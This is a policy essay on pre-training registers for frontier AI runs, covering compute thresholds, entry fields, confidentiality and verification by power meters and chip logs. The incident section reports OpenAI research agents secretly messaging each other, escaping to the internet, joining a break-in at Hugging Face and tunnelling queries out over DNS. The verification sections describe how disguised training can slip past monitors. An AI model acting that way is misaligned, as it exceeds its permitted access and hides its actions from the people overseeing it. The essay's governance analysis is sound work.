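Together they come to 2.6 × 10^25, which is over the European threshold, while the student's own training is well under it. A rule that ignored synthetic data would miss a small model that had picked up many of a large model's abilities.

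The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) also give a rule of thumb for when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified model, with a provider's duties. This happens if the change uses more than a third of the original training compute. The rule leaves out small modifications, but when the original model is very large, it leaves out large ones too. A third of the example run is about 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP, or 30 days on the same cluster, so another company could use ten times the Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP to change the model and still fall short of a third. A register could avoid this by requiring a new entry once a modification passes a third of the original compute or 10^25 FLOP, whichever is lower.

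Ball and Ramakrishnan list harder cases. Training runs often fail and restart from a saved copy, so the developer repeats some of the work. The developer may also spend weeks on a technique that turns out to be useless. A model might one day keep learning from its users after release, so training would never end. Or a registered model might design a better architecture, which the developer could then use to train a powerful successor with too little compute to require registration. States could settle these questions differently, so that a model covered in one state was exempt in another, and companies would have a reason to prefer whichever method kept them below the threshold.

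These are serious problems for a licence, but a register can use cruder rules, since a mistake only means that a developer has to fill in a form. It could count all the compute used to change a model's weights or produce data for that purpose, including restarts and failed runs. If a model is trained continually, the register could ask its developer for a new total every three months. Compute rules have no good way to cover a successor model that takes little compute to train, which is one reason to keep the spending test as well.

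### Whether a compute threshold is worth having

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that training compute is a poor guide to risk and that any threshold based on it may soon be obsolete. Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude measure of what a model can do and an even cruder measure of the harm it might cause. They defend a threshold as a first filter for choosing which models officials should look at, and argue that the safeguards each model needs should then be based on tests of the model itself.

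A first filter has to work before training, which rules out alternatives such as testing the model or counting its users. Heim and Koessler add that a compute threshold is hard to dodge, since a developer that cuts compute to stay under it will usually end up with a weaker model.

That claim is less convincing now. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before it answers. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, o1-mini, a much smaller version, almost certainly used less than 10^26 FLOP but could beat many leading models at coding and mathematics. The later o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in both. These models also do better when they have more time to reason, and training thresholds don't count the computing power this uses. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI explains that its internal safety rules, unlike the framework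 it wrote to meet legal requirements, do not depend on compute thresholds set by law.

Officials also revise their thresholds. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) reports that a working paper preceding the European guidelines suggested about 10^22 FLOP as a sign that a model is general-purpose. The final guidelines raised the figure to 10^23, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*. The example cluster would reach 10^23 FLOP in about 42 minutes.

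Hooker's criticism would defeat a law that used compute alone to decide which models are safe. It matters less for a register, which only has to list most of the runs worth asking about. But a compute threshold now misses more of those runs than it did in 2024, and no single number will fix that. Heim and Koessler see reasons to lower a threshold over time, as algorithms improve, and to raise it, as cheaper chips bring companies with fewer resources above it. A register could use two thresholds. Any company would report a run above 10^26 FLOP, and companies that meet the spending test would also report runs above 10^25 FLOP, perhaps in quarterly batches, since a large cluster can finish a run of that size in three days.

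### Is release too late?

Two incidents at OpenAI in 2026 happened before a model's release, which is when most people first hear of a model and when a legislature might reasonably require registration.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in May and June the company began training several research models by reinforcement learning and did not intend to release any of them. The models worked as agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools, and OpenAI meant to keep most of them apart. On 12 May, during a training run, one agent left a note for others in an internal service for installing software. Two weeks later an agent reached the internet through the same service. An internal team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related security incident on 5 July did not know how much the agents had been communicating.

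OpenAI then tested the models' hacking skills with reduced safeguards, and agents broke into Hugging Face. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and the company disclosed its involvement on 21 July, ten weeks after the first note. METR's investigation mostly covered 7 to 13 July and did not cover the earlier events in training, so the account of May and June comes from OpenAI.

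An internal OpenAI research model caused most of the damage. OpenAI never planned to release it, so a rule requiring registration at release would have left it unregistered. OpenAI describes the model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which it did release, so a compute threshold would probably have covered both or neither, though the company has not published a FLOP figure for either.

An entry filed before training would have been useful after the break-in. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, five days before OpenAI said that its models were responsible. With a list of large runs under way, officials could have spent those days asking a handful of developers whether their systems were involved. The entry would not have stopped the agents, because officials reading a form would have seen even less than OpenAI's own leaders, who missed the warning signs.

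The second incident happened on 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its controls. An agent working on a search task sent questions to an outside chatbot through the system that translates website names into network addresses. OpenAI was still training and evaluating the model, according to Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026). According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the company's monitoring caught the behaviour within 15 minutes, and it halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. This was OpenAI's second pause in under three months, and a register that recorded only releases would have shown neither pause.

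In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, OpenAI divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model must pass a safety review before each move. According to 日本時事新聞, the company treats the move from research to internal use as a large change in risk because the model gains access to the internet, staff messages and the company's source code. OpenAI goes further in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, where it argues that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI may take this position partly because it is under scrutiny and wants to appear responsible. But if it can prepare such documents during training, it can hardly object that filling in a short registration form beforehand is too much work.

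### Choosing the moment

The developer of the example run could file at any of six moments.

| Moment | When it falls in the example run | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Company approves the plan | Before day 1 | Companies change and cancel plans |
| Training starts | Day 1 | Officials have no time to ask questions first |
| Compute passes the threshold | Day 3 for 10^25 FLOP; day 29 for 10^26 | Depends on the counting method; training is well under way |
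| Training ends | Day 90 | The developer decides when a run has ended |
| Staff start using the model | After day 90, or earlier with an unfinished version | Outsiders can't see it |
| Release | Weeks or months later, or never | Misses models that stay inside the company |

Requiring developers to file when they approve a training plan gives officials the most warning, but it invites entries for runs that may never happen, much like the "paper satellites" in satellite registries. Requiring them to file a fixed period before the start, such as 30 days, would avoid most of these entries, because by then a developer has usually reserved its chips. An expiry date on unconfirmed entries would remove the rest. For runs that a developer decides on late, the five days' notice in the Chemical Weapons Convention is a reasonable model.

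A developer may plan to stop a run at 8 × 10^25 FLOP, then extend it because the results are good. It should have to file as soon as its estimate of the run's total compute passes the threshold, even if the compute used so far has not. The same entry would need short updates when a new stage of reinforcement learning starts, when staff begin using the model, and when the company releases it. A long pause for safety reasons should also require an update, since the developer has learned something about the model that it didn't know when it filed.

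## What an entry for a training run should record

A developer that files 30 days before a run knows its plans but not how the model will turn out, so it can state the plans in the first filing and add the facts later. *AI Model Registries* by McKernon and colleagues, the most detailed design for an AI register, instead covers finished models that developers are about to release.

### The 2024 blueprint

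McKernon and colleagues would have each developer report:

- its legal name, registration number, address and an emergency contact
- the model's name and main uses, and whether its weights, data or code are open to the public
- the number of parameters, both in total and active
- the compute used for training, including fine-tuning
- the number of training tokens, and the types of data, chosen from a list
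- the general design of the model
- the combined speed of the clusters, and the name of any cloud provider
- the security measures that protect the weights, data and code
- the methods and results of any tests it has carried out
- how it will monitor the model after release

The compute and total parameter figures need to be within 10 per cent of the true values, and the token count within 5 per cent. For the example run, any compute figure from about 2.8 to 3.4 × 10^26 FLOP would be accurate enough.

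McKernon and colleagues' main principle is to ask only for information that serves a stated purpose. They therefore leave out the sources and copyright status of training data, which developers would fight to keep private. But their purposes include monitoring AI, enforcing rules, preparing new rules and building expertise in government, and almost any question would serve one of these. They keep the field on the model's design even though they expect officials to struggle to interpret the answers and developers to answer vaguely. A stricter rule would include a field only if its supporters can name a decision that an official might make differently because of the answer.

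Developers would confirm or correct their entries twice a year. McKernon and colleagues thought the quarterly reports that the Commerce Department proposed in 2024 would put constant pressure on companies and add little, while yearly updates would leave entries out of date. To reduce paperwork further, a developer could group similar models into a family. A new version would need only a name, unless it exceeded the family's best earlier model by about 20 per cent in size, compute, data or a dangerous ability.

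McKernon and colleagues considered registration during development and decided against it for now. Developers can't report test results before training, and would have to register many models they never release. Officials would need more staff and more cooperation from companies. These were reasonable arguments in 2024. But McKernon and colleagues also observe that drugs, pesticides and nuclear plants must be registered before they can harm the public, and they accept that an AI model might do harm during testing. An unreleased OpenAI model has since helped break into another company, so their own comparison now supports registration before training.

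### Changing the form for a run

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a 2025 paper, proposes that developers register frontier systems whether or not they plan to release them. Some of the blueprint's fields, such as test results, can't be filled in that early. An entry should record both planned and actual compute. It should also record the run's start date, location, starting weights and, ideally, the conditions under which the developer would stop it, none of which appears in the blueprint.

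Twice-yearly updates are too slow during training, because the example run could start and finish between two of them. A developer should report events as they happen, such as the start, the end or a large change of plan. After the run, it makes sense for the developer to confirm the entry twice a year for as long as anybody uses the model. Officials would then know that a missing confirmation means something is wrong, whereas the FAA could not tell whether anything was wrong when aircraft owners failed to answer its letters.

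The table lists the fields that a run needs.

| Field | Decision it helps officials make | Company record behind it | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible person and owner | Whom to call, or sue | Company filings; record of who approved the run | Low, apart from personal contact details |
| Purpose | Which specialists should read the entry | Project approval | Moderate until release |
| Planned and actual compute | Whether the duty applies; which runs to look at first | Budget; cluster logs | High until release |
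| Chips, site and compute provider | Whom to ask for confirmation | Purchase records or cloud contract | High |
| Dates | When to ask questions; when an unused entry lapses | Chip bookings; job logs | High until release |
| Parent model | Whether linked runs pass the threshold together | Record of saved weights | Moderate |
| Data in outline | Whether a lower threshold applies, as for biology | Data inventory | Moderate |
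| Security of the weights | Whom to warn or help first | Security assessment | High |
| Planned tests and stopping conditions | Whether a later result called for a pause | Test plan | Moderate |
| Results | Whether to ask for closer testing | Test reports | Very high if they reveal a dangerous skill |
| Internal use | Whether staff outside the training team face new risks | Access logs | Moderate |
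| Changes to the plan | Whether the earlier answers still hold | Revised approval | Same as the field that changed |

The records behind an entry matter as much as its fields. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, points out that state laws require developers to report safety incidents but don't specify what evidence they must keep. A registration law could require developers to keep the records behind each answer for a fixed time. Under a related New York rule, a developer that blacks out part of a published safety document must keep the full text for five years (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*, 2026).

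### Who, why, where and when

The contacts on New York's register answer inquiries about the company and may know little about a particular run. An entry for a run should name the person who approved it and give a telephone number that somebody answers at night. After the Hugging Face break-in, for instance, officials would have needed to reach someone who could look through the agents' logs.

A purpose field has limited value because AI developers could truthfully write "general-purpose model" for nearly every large run, much as drug companies wrote "investigational drug" on the trials register. A short list of options would at least prevent empty phrases. Recording whether the developer intends to release the model would be more useful, because outsiders will have no other chance to learn about one that stays inside the company.

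The developer should record the planned total compute and show the calculation, giving the number of chips, their peak speed, the number format and the expected utilisation. It should amend the entry if the forecast later changes by more than 10 per cent. This threshold matches the margin of error in the blueprint and spares companies from reporting small changes.

Location is the most disputed field. McKernon and colleagues would leave it out, because a list of sites could help saboteurs and spies, and because companies would resist giving it. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* would have developers document where their clusters are and who provides them. An official can manage without the training location for a model already on sale, but needs it for a run in progress to compare the entry with electricity or chip records. A cluster of 100,000 chips is also hard to hide, so listing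 its site would mostly reveal which company is using it, and when. The entry could give a site code, and the authority could keep the matching addresses in a separate system, so that a thief would have to break into both.

### Parents, data and security

The entry should give the registration number of any earlier model whose weights the run starts from, or whose output it trains on, so that officials can add up the compute. If the earlier model belongs to another company and is unregistered, the entry would have to give its name and version instead.

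The blueprint's list of data types includes biological data and data on chemical toxicity. An entry should record whether a run used either, because this can change which rules apply, as it did under the revoked American order, which set a lower threshold for biological models. The entry should also give the share of the data that other models generated, since that affects the compute total. It doesn't need to list websites or books.

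For security, the blueprint suggests adopting a standard scale, such as the five-level one from the research organisation RAND. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, wrote that no company had yet reached the third level, at which a developer could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees from stealing a model. A full description of a developer's security would be more useful to officials than a single number, but also more useful to thieves. Even the numbers are sensitive when put together, since they would show which developer's models are easiest to steal.

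### Tests, results and internal use

Belfield proposes starting with a duty to notify the government before a large run. Later, a company might also have to send evidence of the abilities and risks it expects, details of its security and its plans for testing. Eventually the run might need a regulator's approval, which would be licensing. In a register entry, the developer would describe its tests and stopping conditions, and officials could ask about them but not reject them.

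Stating in advance which results would make a developer pause training is useful for the same reason as registering a clinical trial's primary outcome, because it records what the developer considered important before the results are known. Suppose a developer writes before training that it will pause if the model can break into a test network unaided. If the model does so on day 60 and training continues, the developer has broken its own published or filed commitment and can't easily claim that it never considered the result important. "We will monitor for safety issues" would commit it to nothing, so the form should require a named test, a limit and an action for each condition.

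McKernon and colleagues would make developers share results from whatever tests they choose to carry out. On its own, this could discourage a company from running a test that might produce bad results. Asking for the test plan first reduces the problem, because officials can see which results are missing. But the shared results would include successful attempts to get round a model's safeguards, which a thief could use directly. It would be safer for the register to hold only the test's name, its date and whether the model passed the developer's limit, and for the company to keep the full report.

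Under New York's separate rule on internal use, a developer that has made no risk assessment has nothing to summarise. The register needs only a few facts that exist even without an assessment: when staff began using the model, roughly how many use it, and whether it can reach the internet or the company's own code.

### A sample entry

Suppose a company, Example AI, rents the cluster for the example run. It files its entry on 30 January 2027, starts training on 1 March and expects to finish on 29 May. On 19 May, day 80, it decides to add 18 days of reinforcement learning. At the planned 40 per cent utilisation, the extra work would raise the total from 3.1 to 3.7 × 10^26 FLOP, 20 per cent over the plan, so the company files an amendment.

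In the event, the chips average only 30 per cent utilisation during the added stage, because they spend more time waiting while the model finishes its attempts. The actual total is

100,000 × 10^15 × (0.4 × 7.78 million + 0.3 × 1.56 million) ≈ 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP.

The final column shows who could see each answer.

| Field | Filed 30 January 2027 | Completed 30 June 2027 | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
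| Entry and status | 2027-004, planned | 2027-004, completed | Public |
| Developer and owner | Example AI, owned by Example Holdings | No change | Public |
| Responsible person | Head of training; 24-hour number; two substitutes | No change | Regulator |
| Purpose | General-purpose model; release intended | No change | Public after release |
| Compute | 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP; 16-bit numbers; 40 per cent utilisation | 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP; 40 per cent, then 30 per cent | Regulator; public sees "over 10^26" after release |
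| Chips, site and provider | 100,000 chips at 10^15 FLOP per second; site D-17; Example Cloud | No change | Regulator |
| Dates | 1 March to 29 May | 1 March to 16 June | Public after release |
| Parent model | None | None | Public after release |
| Data in outline | 5.2 × 10^13 tokens of text and code; none written by other models | Same, plus the model's attempts at coding and mathematics tasks | Regulator |
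| Security of the weights | Level 2 of 5, by the company's own assessment | Level 3, by an outside assessment in May | Regulator |
| Tests and stopping conditions | Hacking and biology tests on days 30, 60 and 90; pause if the model passes a set limit or reaches the internet | All done, plus a further test on day 108; no pause | Regulator |
| Results | None yet | Below both limits; hacking score rose sharply after day 90 | Regulator |
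| Internal use | Planned for 200 research staff after the last test | 180 staff since 21 June; access to company code, none to the internet | Regulator |
| Changes to the plan | None | Amendment 1, 19 May: 18 days of reinforcement learning added; forecast 3.7 × 10^26 FLOP | Regulator |

An official reading the completed entry would probably ask about the hacking score first, because it rose during the stage the company had not originally planned and the model can now read the company's code. The overrun alone is unremarkable. A version history would keep the January figures beside the later ones, so the official could see that the company reported the change four weeks before training ended.

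The formula 6 × N × D leaves out the reinforcement learning, so with 5.2 × 10^13 tokens it still gives 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP. A developer that used it for the completed entry would understate the total by about 13 per cent.

### What the public should see

McKernon and colleagues would keep the register confidential, except that anyone could look up whether a particular model is in it. They worry that a public register would let rivals copy designs and criminals learn how to misuse models, and that publishing compute figures would encourage companies to race. A private register would also be quicker to set up, because companies would resist it less.

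Keeping entries confidential would give up the outside scrutiny that exposed most of the faults in the clinical trials register. But most of the commercial harm comes from early disclosure, because a rival can use a start date and a compute figure to estimate when to expect a competing model. Those facts are much less useful to rivals once the model is on sale, so publishing a few of them at release would give researchers something to check with little harm to the developer. A model that stays inside the company needs a different publication date, perhaps a year after the run ends.

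The *Model Documentation Form*, part of the code of practice for the EU AI Act, marks each item as meant for the AI Office, national authorities or companies that build on the model. The form covers topics including the training process, data, computing resources and energy use, according to AKD's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Companies that build on the model should receive their items without asking, while the AI Office and national authorities get theirs only on request and must state the legal basis and purpose.

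Leaving the documents with the developer until someone needs them leaves less for a thief to find in a government database. But when the FAA left details with aircraft trustees in the same way, the trustees often couldn't supply them when auditors asked. It seems reasonable to leave long test reports with the developer, but the register should already contain the facts that officials would need in the first hours of an emergency.

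### If someone steals the register

In 2015 hackers based in China stole 22.1 million records from the US Office of Personnel Management. McKernon and colleagues cite the theft as a reason to collect less. A training register would hold far fewer records, but a foreign government could learn from a few dozen entries where the most valuable models are, how well their developers guard them, and what the models can do.

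Encryption and access controls help protect sensitive information, but the safest option is for the authority not to collect it. This is a strong reason to leave out network diagrams, detailed security plans and instructions for defeating safeguards. It is a weaker reason to leave out the name of a cloud provider, which a capable spy agency could probably find out anyway. Site addresses and security levels fall in between, and the authority should store them apart from the main entries and log everyone who opens them.

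Section 1422 of New York's AI law (New York State Senate, *Reporting*, 2026) requires DIGIT to take reasonable precautions so that only authorised staff see reports on internal use. It also exempts those reports, and reports of serious incidents, from the state's public-records law. California's law has similar exemptions (CounselStack). Neither state's exemptions mention entries for training runs. If New York added runs to its disclosure statement, it should expressly protect them, or developers would have to rely on whatever general exceptions the records law contains.

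### Sharing entries between states

There is a good case for letting states exchange entries. A developer may have its headquarters in California, a cluster in Texas and customers in New York, and after the explosion at West, officials found that one agency had information that another lacked.

Section 1422 already lets DIGIT pass incident reports and summaries of internal risk to other government bodies. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes sending such reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. DIGIT is part of New York's Department of Financial Services, which should make this easier to arrange. Using an existing system also means that each state doesn't have to build its own, probably on a small budget.

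A secure channel protects a report in transit, but the receiving state then holds a copy under its own records law, and New York's exemption may not override that law. More copies also give thieves more places to try. States could limit both problems by routinely sharing only an index that lists each entry's number, the developer's name and the state where the cluster is. An official in another state who needed the full entry could request it and give a reason, much as the European form requires. The power in section 1422 does not cover entries for training runs, so New York might need a new rule or law before it could share them.

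### The burden, and a minimum set

Belfield argues that sharing a risk assessment before a run would add little work, because companies already plan such expensive projects carefully and check the risks. The same is true of most fields in the sample entry. If preparing the entry, including the amendment and the final filing, takes 300 hours of staff time at $200 an hour, it would cost $60,000, or 0.02 per cent of the cost of a $300 million run. Even at ten times that cost, the paperwork would not affect whether a company could afford to train the model.

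The larger burdens are harder to measure. Lawyers will want to review anything that goes to a regulator, which can take days. Engineers may also write less frankly about a model's faults if they expect officials to read the document. These problems arise mainly with the descriptive fields, such as risks, tests and security, and hardly at all with dates and chip counts.

Filing the same facts in several places is a more avoidable burden. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) reports that California, New York and Illinois all let developers meet certain state duties by following substantially equivalent federal standards. In New York, a developer that uses this option for incident reports must tell DIGIT and copy DIGIT on its reports to the federal authorities. A registration law could similarly let a company fill in one form and send it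 to every authority entitled to it.

A minimum set should contain the fields without which officials could not contact the developer, connect the entry to other records or tell that it was out of date:

- the developer, its owner and a responsible person
- planned and actual compute, with the figures behind them
- the number of chips, the site and the compute provider
- start and end dates
- any parent or teacher model
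- whether the developer intends to release the model, and when staff start using it
- large changes to any of these

If the law sets a lower threshold for runs that use mainly biological data, the entry should also include a box to tick for them. The site's location is the only item on the list whose theft could do serious damage, but it should be included because an entry without it is very hard to check.

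Security levels, stopping conditions and test results should come next, once the authority has staff who can judge them. A detailed test report would be little use to an office as thinly staffed as DIGIT. Of the three, stopping conditions are the most important to add early, because a developer can't credibly supply them after the run. The entry can omit the model's detailed design, since it is among a developer's most valuable secrets and it is hard to name a decision that would depend on it.

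DIGIT could start with the minimum set of fields and add others under the power set out in New York State Senate's *Rulemaking authority* (2026), so the legislature doesn't have to fix the later fields in advance. DIGIT could add a field when it can name a decision that couldn't be made without that information.

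## Checking whether an entry is true

Every answer in the sample entry comes from Example AI, which may want the run to look smaller or safer than it was. An authority can test those answers with methods ranging from a few minutes of arithmetic to repeating part of the training. The quickest checks should come first, because officials can apply them to every entry and use the results to choose which runs to inspect.

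### Sums, contracts and invoices

Software can flag an entry if the number of chips, their peak speed, the utilisation and the dates are inconsistent with the stated compute. But false figures can also be consistent with each other. If Example AI had claimed 12 per cent utilisation instead of 40, its planned total would have come to 9.3 × 10^25 FLOP, just under the New York threshold, and the entry would have passed this check. An official would then want to know why the company had rented 100,000 chips and left them idle most of the time. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls such questions sanity checks, and gives the example of a large AI company that claims to have spent $1 billion of computing on weather simulations.

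The hardware also limits how much computation the run could have used. In 90 days, 100,000 chips running constantly at peak speed could perform 7.8 × 10^26 FLOP in the stated number format, so the true total must be lower, whatever utilisation the developer reports.

Officials can next compare the entry with outside records. Example AI rents its chips, so Example Cloud's contract and invoices should match the entry's chip count, site and dates. The first 90 days used 216 million chip-hours. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the bill would be $432 million, which should appear in both companies' accounts. Baker and colleagues accept that a company could forge financial documents, but think this is harder where employees have a safe way to report it. If a developer owns its data centre, there are no rental records to compare, and officials would have to use its chip purchases and electricity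 bills instead. Invoices also can't show what the chips did, or whether they ran at all, since a provider may charge for reserved chips that sit idle.

### What the electricity meter confirms

Suppose that each chip in the example cluster accounts for 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of networking, cooling and other overheads. The cluster then draws 140 megawatts, and over the planned 90 days it uses

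140 MW × 24 hours × 90 ≈ 302,000 MWh, or 302 GWh.

The 18 extra days would add about 60 GWh. Officials can compare these figures with readings from the electricity supplier, which has no obvious reason to help Example AI mislead them.

Idle chips use far less power than busy ones. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports measurements of 63 to 96 watts on an idle A100, an older AI chip, and its companion paper, *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), gives about 370 watts for a busy one. A reading near 302 GWh would confirm that roughly the stated number of chips ran hard for roughly the stated time. A reading of 100 GWh would mean something in the entry was wrong. Hourly readings would also show when the heavy use started and stopped.

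The reading can't tell officials what the chips computed. The same 302 GWh could have gone into one large run, several small ones, or answering customers' questions. It doesn't even fix the number of operations, because the energy that an operation takes depends on the number format, the values being multiplied and the chip's voltage. Kimpson and colleagues worked out how much undeclared computing could fit under a reading that still looks honest:

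H ≤ ((r₁ − r₀) × D + E) / h.

Here H is the number of hidden operations and D the number declared. A declared operation uses between r₀ and r₁ joules, E is the uncertainty about the energy used for things other than computing, and h is the least energy a hidden operation could use. The hidden work must also fit into the time that the declared work leaves free.

On the A100, a declared operation used between 1.10 and 2.19 trillionths of a joule, so the energy needed for the same declared work could vary by a factor of two. In the worst case, the energy record can't rule out hidden computing equal to 1.16 times the machine's full capacity in the declared format. The figure can exceed 1 because hidden work might use a faster, less precise number format. The 1.16 figure is a cautious upper limit, but when Kimpson and colleagues tested a disguised workload on a real chip, the hidden computing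 equaled 0.41 of capacity.

The limit falls as inspectors learn more. The last column applies the A100 figures to the example cluster, though that cluster's chips would behave somewhat differently.

| What inspectors know | Hidden computing they can't rule out, as a share of capacity | Example cluster, 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Energy use and the declared number format | 1.16 | 9.0 × 10^26 operations |
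| Also the energy cost of the declared work, from rerunning it | 0.34 | 2.6 × 10^26 |
| Also that hidden work would resemble certain AI workloads, and that the chips were in use throughout | 0.059 | 4.6 × 10^25 |

From energy data alone, inspectors could not rule out hidden work almost three times the size of the declared run. Rerunning the declared work helps only if they also know the chips' clock speed, and Kimpson and colleagues say that no method for observing it is ready for use. Without the clock speed, the limit stays at about 1. The figure in the last row depends on assumptions about what a cheat would want to compute, and an inspector may not be able to justify those assumptions.

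### Telling training from other work

Training leaves a pattern in a chip's power use. After processing a batch of examples, the chip adjusts the model's weights, a short stage that uses less power. This stage doesn't occur in inference, when a finished model is answering questions. Workload classification uses such patterns to identify the kind of job a chip is running.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200, a newer chip than the A100. They recorded 930 five-second traces of 17 open models, with 4 to 21 billion parameters, and of 25 conditions without AI, including an idle chip. Their software distinguished training, inference and other computing with 97 per cent accuracy on previously unseen models. They then disguised training as inference in four ways. An improved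 version of the software caught at least 99 per cent of the traces for three of the disguises and between 48 and 88 per cent for the fourth. Adding a rule that checks for the weight adjustment raised the rate for the fourth to at least 98 per cent. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent.

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used sensors already built into the chips, which avoids the need to install probes. They tested 93 training workloads, 59 of them disguised, along with 40 inference workloads and 19 unrelated ones. Gargiulo and Kulp report that the method was 98.2 per cent accurate on average but only 42.6 per cent accurate on the hardest disguise. They consider it a worse problem that the operator's own software reads these sensors and could pass on false readings.

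A method from November 2026 is closer to checking a register entry, because it compares a chip's behaviour with what the operator declared. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the current supplied to an H200 GPU in three states (idle, reading prompts and generating text), then flagged anything that differed from those recordings. In 23.4 hours of recordings with a small model of 168 million parameters, the method flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second windows that contained undeclared training. On the main test day, it also caught all 188 episodes of training hidden between stretches of inference, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

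The monitor depends on an honest first recording of "permitted" work. If the operator trains a model while inspectors make that recording, the monitor may classify training as normal and later miss it, with no outward sign of a fault. Kimpson therefore wants inspectors to witness the recording, repeat it over several days and test the monitor on known training runs.

Precise monitoring of the example cluster might need a sensor on each of its 100,000 chips. Kimpson and colleagues studied a cheaper method that uses one meter for a whole data centre. In a large run, the chips compute together and then exchange results about once a second, so the building's power demand rises and falls with each cycle. In simulated power data, a meter that took at least two readings a second detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training, with false alarms in 1 per cent of five-minute observations. The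 best disguise escaped a full day of simulated monitoring in 13 per cent of runs, but in a small real experiment it needed 93 per cent more computing to train a model equally well. Nobody has yet repeated the detection results at a real data centre of this size, and other repetitive jobs could also trigger the detector.

For a run already on the register, classification adds less than these accuracy figures suggest, because Example AI has already said that it was training. The method could help confirm that training began on 1 March and that the cluster switched to other work after 16 June, but it can't identify the model or the data. It may also struggle with the 18 days of reinforcement learning, when the chips spend much of their time generating attempts, which is inference. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the line between training and inference may stop being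 a reliable basis for rules as the two grow more alike.

### Visiting the site and asking the staff

Inspectors at site D-17 could compare the chips' serial numbers with the list behind the entry. They would not have to check all 100,000. If a share q of the installed chips is missing from the list, the chance that a random sample of n chips includes at least one of them is

1 − (1 − q)^n.

If 10 per cent of the chips are missing, checking a sample of 22 gives inspectors a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one missing chip. If only 1 per cent are missing, they need to check 230 for the same chance. As in chemical weapons inspections, the operator could cover unrelated equipment, which matters at a site that serves several customers. Inspectors have to visit during the run, because Example Cloud may rent the same chips to somebody else the day after it ends. That is another reason to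 require an entry before training starts.

Interviews can reveal facts that inspectors can't count, such as why the company trained the model and who was using it by late June. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors whom companies named for well-known models and found 287 for GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. A company that gave a false account of a large run would need many people to keep to it in separate interviews. But the company could share the truth with only a small, trusted group, and Baker and colleagues expect fewer people to be involved as AI takes over more engineering.

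They also suggest letting employees see some of what their employer has told the inspectors and meet regularly with the inspectors in private. A register could adopt a simple version of this immediately by showing an entry to the staff who worked on the run and giving them a confidential way to report mistakes. An engineer who knows that the team trained on another company's model can correct an entry that lists "none" only if they have seen it.

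### Chip logs and training transcripts

To check what data went into a model, inspectors need records from the training itself. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) sets out an influential plan for collecting them. The plan relies on hashes, which are short codes calculated from files. A company can hand over a file's hash without revealing the contents, because nobody can feasibly work backwards from the hash to the file. Inspectors can later confirm that the file has not changed, because even a tiny change would produce a different hash.

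The plan works as follows.

1. At random moments, each chip saves a copy of the part of the model's weights that it holds in memory. It also records a hash of that copy where the operator can't alter it.
2. The developer keeps a training transcript, which contains the training data in the order of use, the settings, and copies of all the weights saved at intervals, called checkpoints. It gives the inspectors hashes of these.
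3. Inspectors choose chips at random, check their serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and read the recorded hashes.
4. For each hash, the developer must produce a transcript of the run that led to those weights. A chip's share of a large model contains millions or billions of numbers, so a different run would almost certainly not produce the same ones.
5. On computers that both sides trust, the inspectors repeat a few short stretches of the training and see whether they arrive at roughly the next checkpoint.

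Shavit calculated that if a company has 100,000 chips and the threshold is about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, inspectors who examine 60 chips a year would have a 90 per cent chance of finding evidence of a run within a month of its end. The calculation applies to runs of at least twice the threshold, such as the example run, and assumes that each chip saves a copy about every ten days.

Shavit described several parts of this design as unsolved. Companies had already bought hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the necessary security features. Nobody had a proven way to stop a developer from inventing a transcript that fitted the saved weights. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), Scher and Thiergart rated logging weights on chips as moderately feasible and one to five years away.

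### Proof of training data

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) turned part of the plan into working tests in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. In what they call proof-of-training-data, a developer tries to convince an inspector that a particular set of data produced a particular model.

First, before training, the developer calculates a hash of the whole dataset and uses it to set both the model's random starting weights and the order of the data. Changing a single example would change the order completely, which makes it very hard to devise a false dataset later that fits the real checkpoints.

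The next test uses a short-lived kind of memory. A model does slightly better on text that it has just trained on than on similar text that it has never seen. For an example d and a checkpoint W, Choi and colleagues measure

M(d, W) = average error on unseen examples − error on d.

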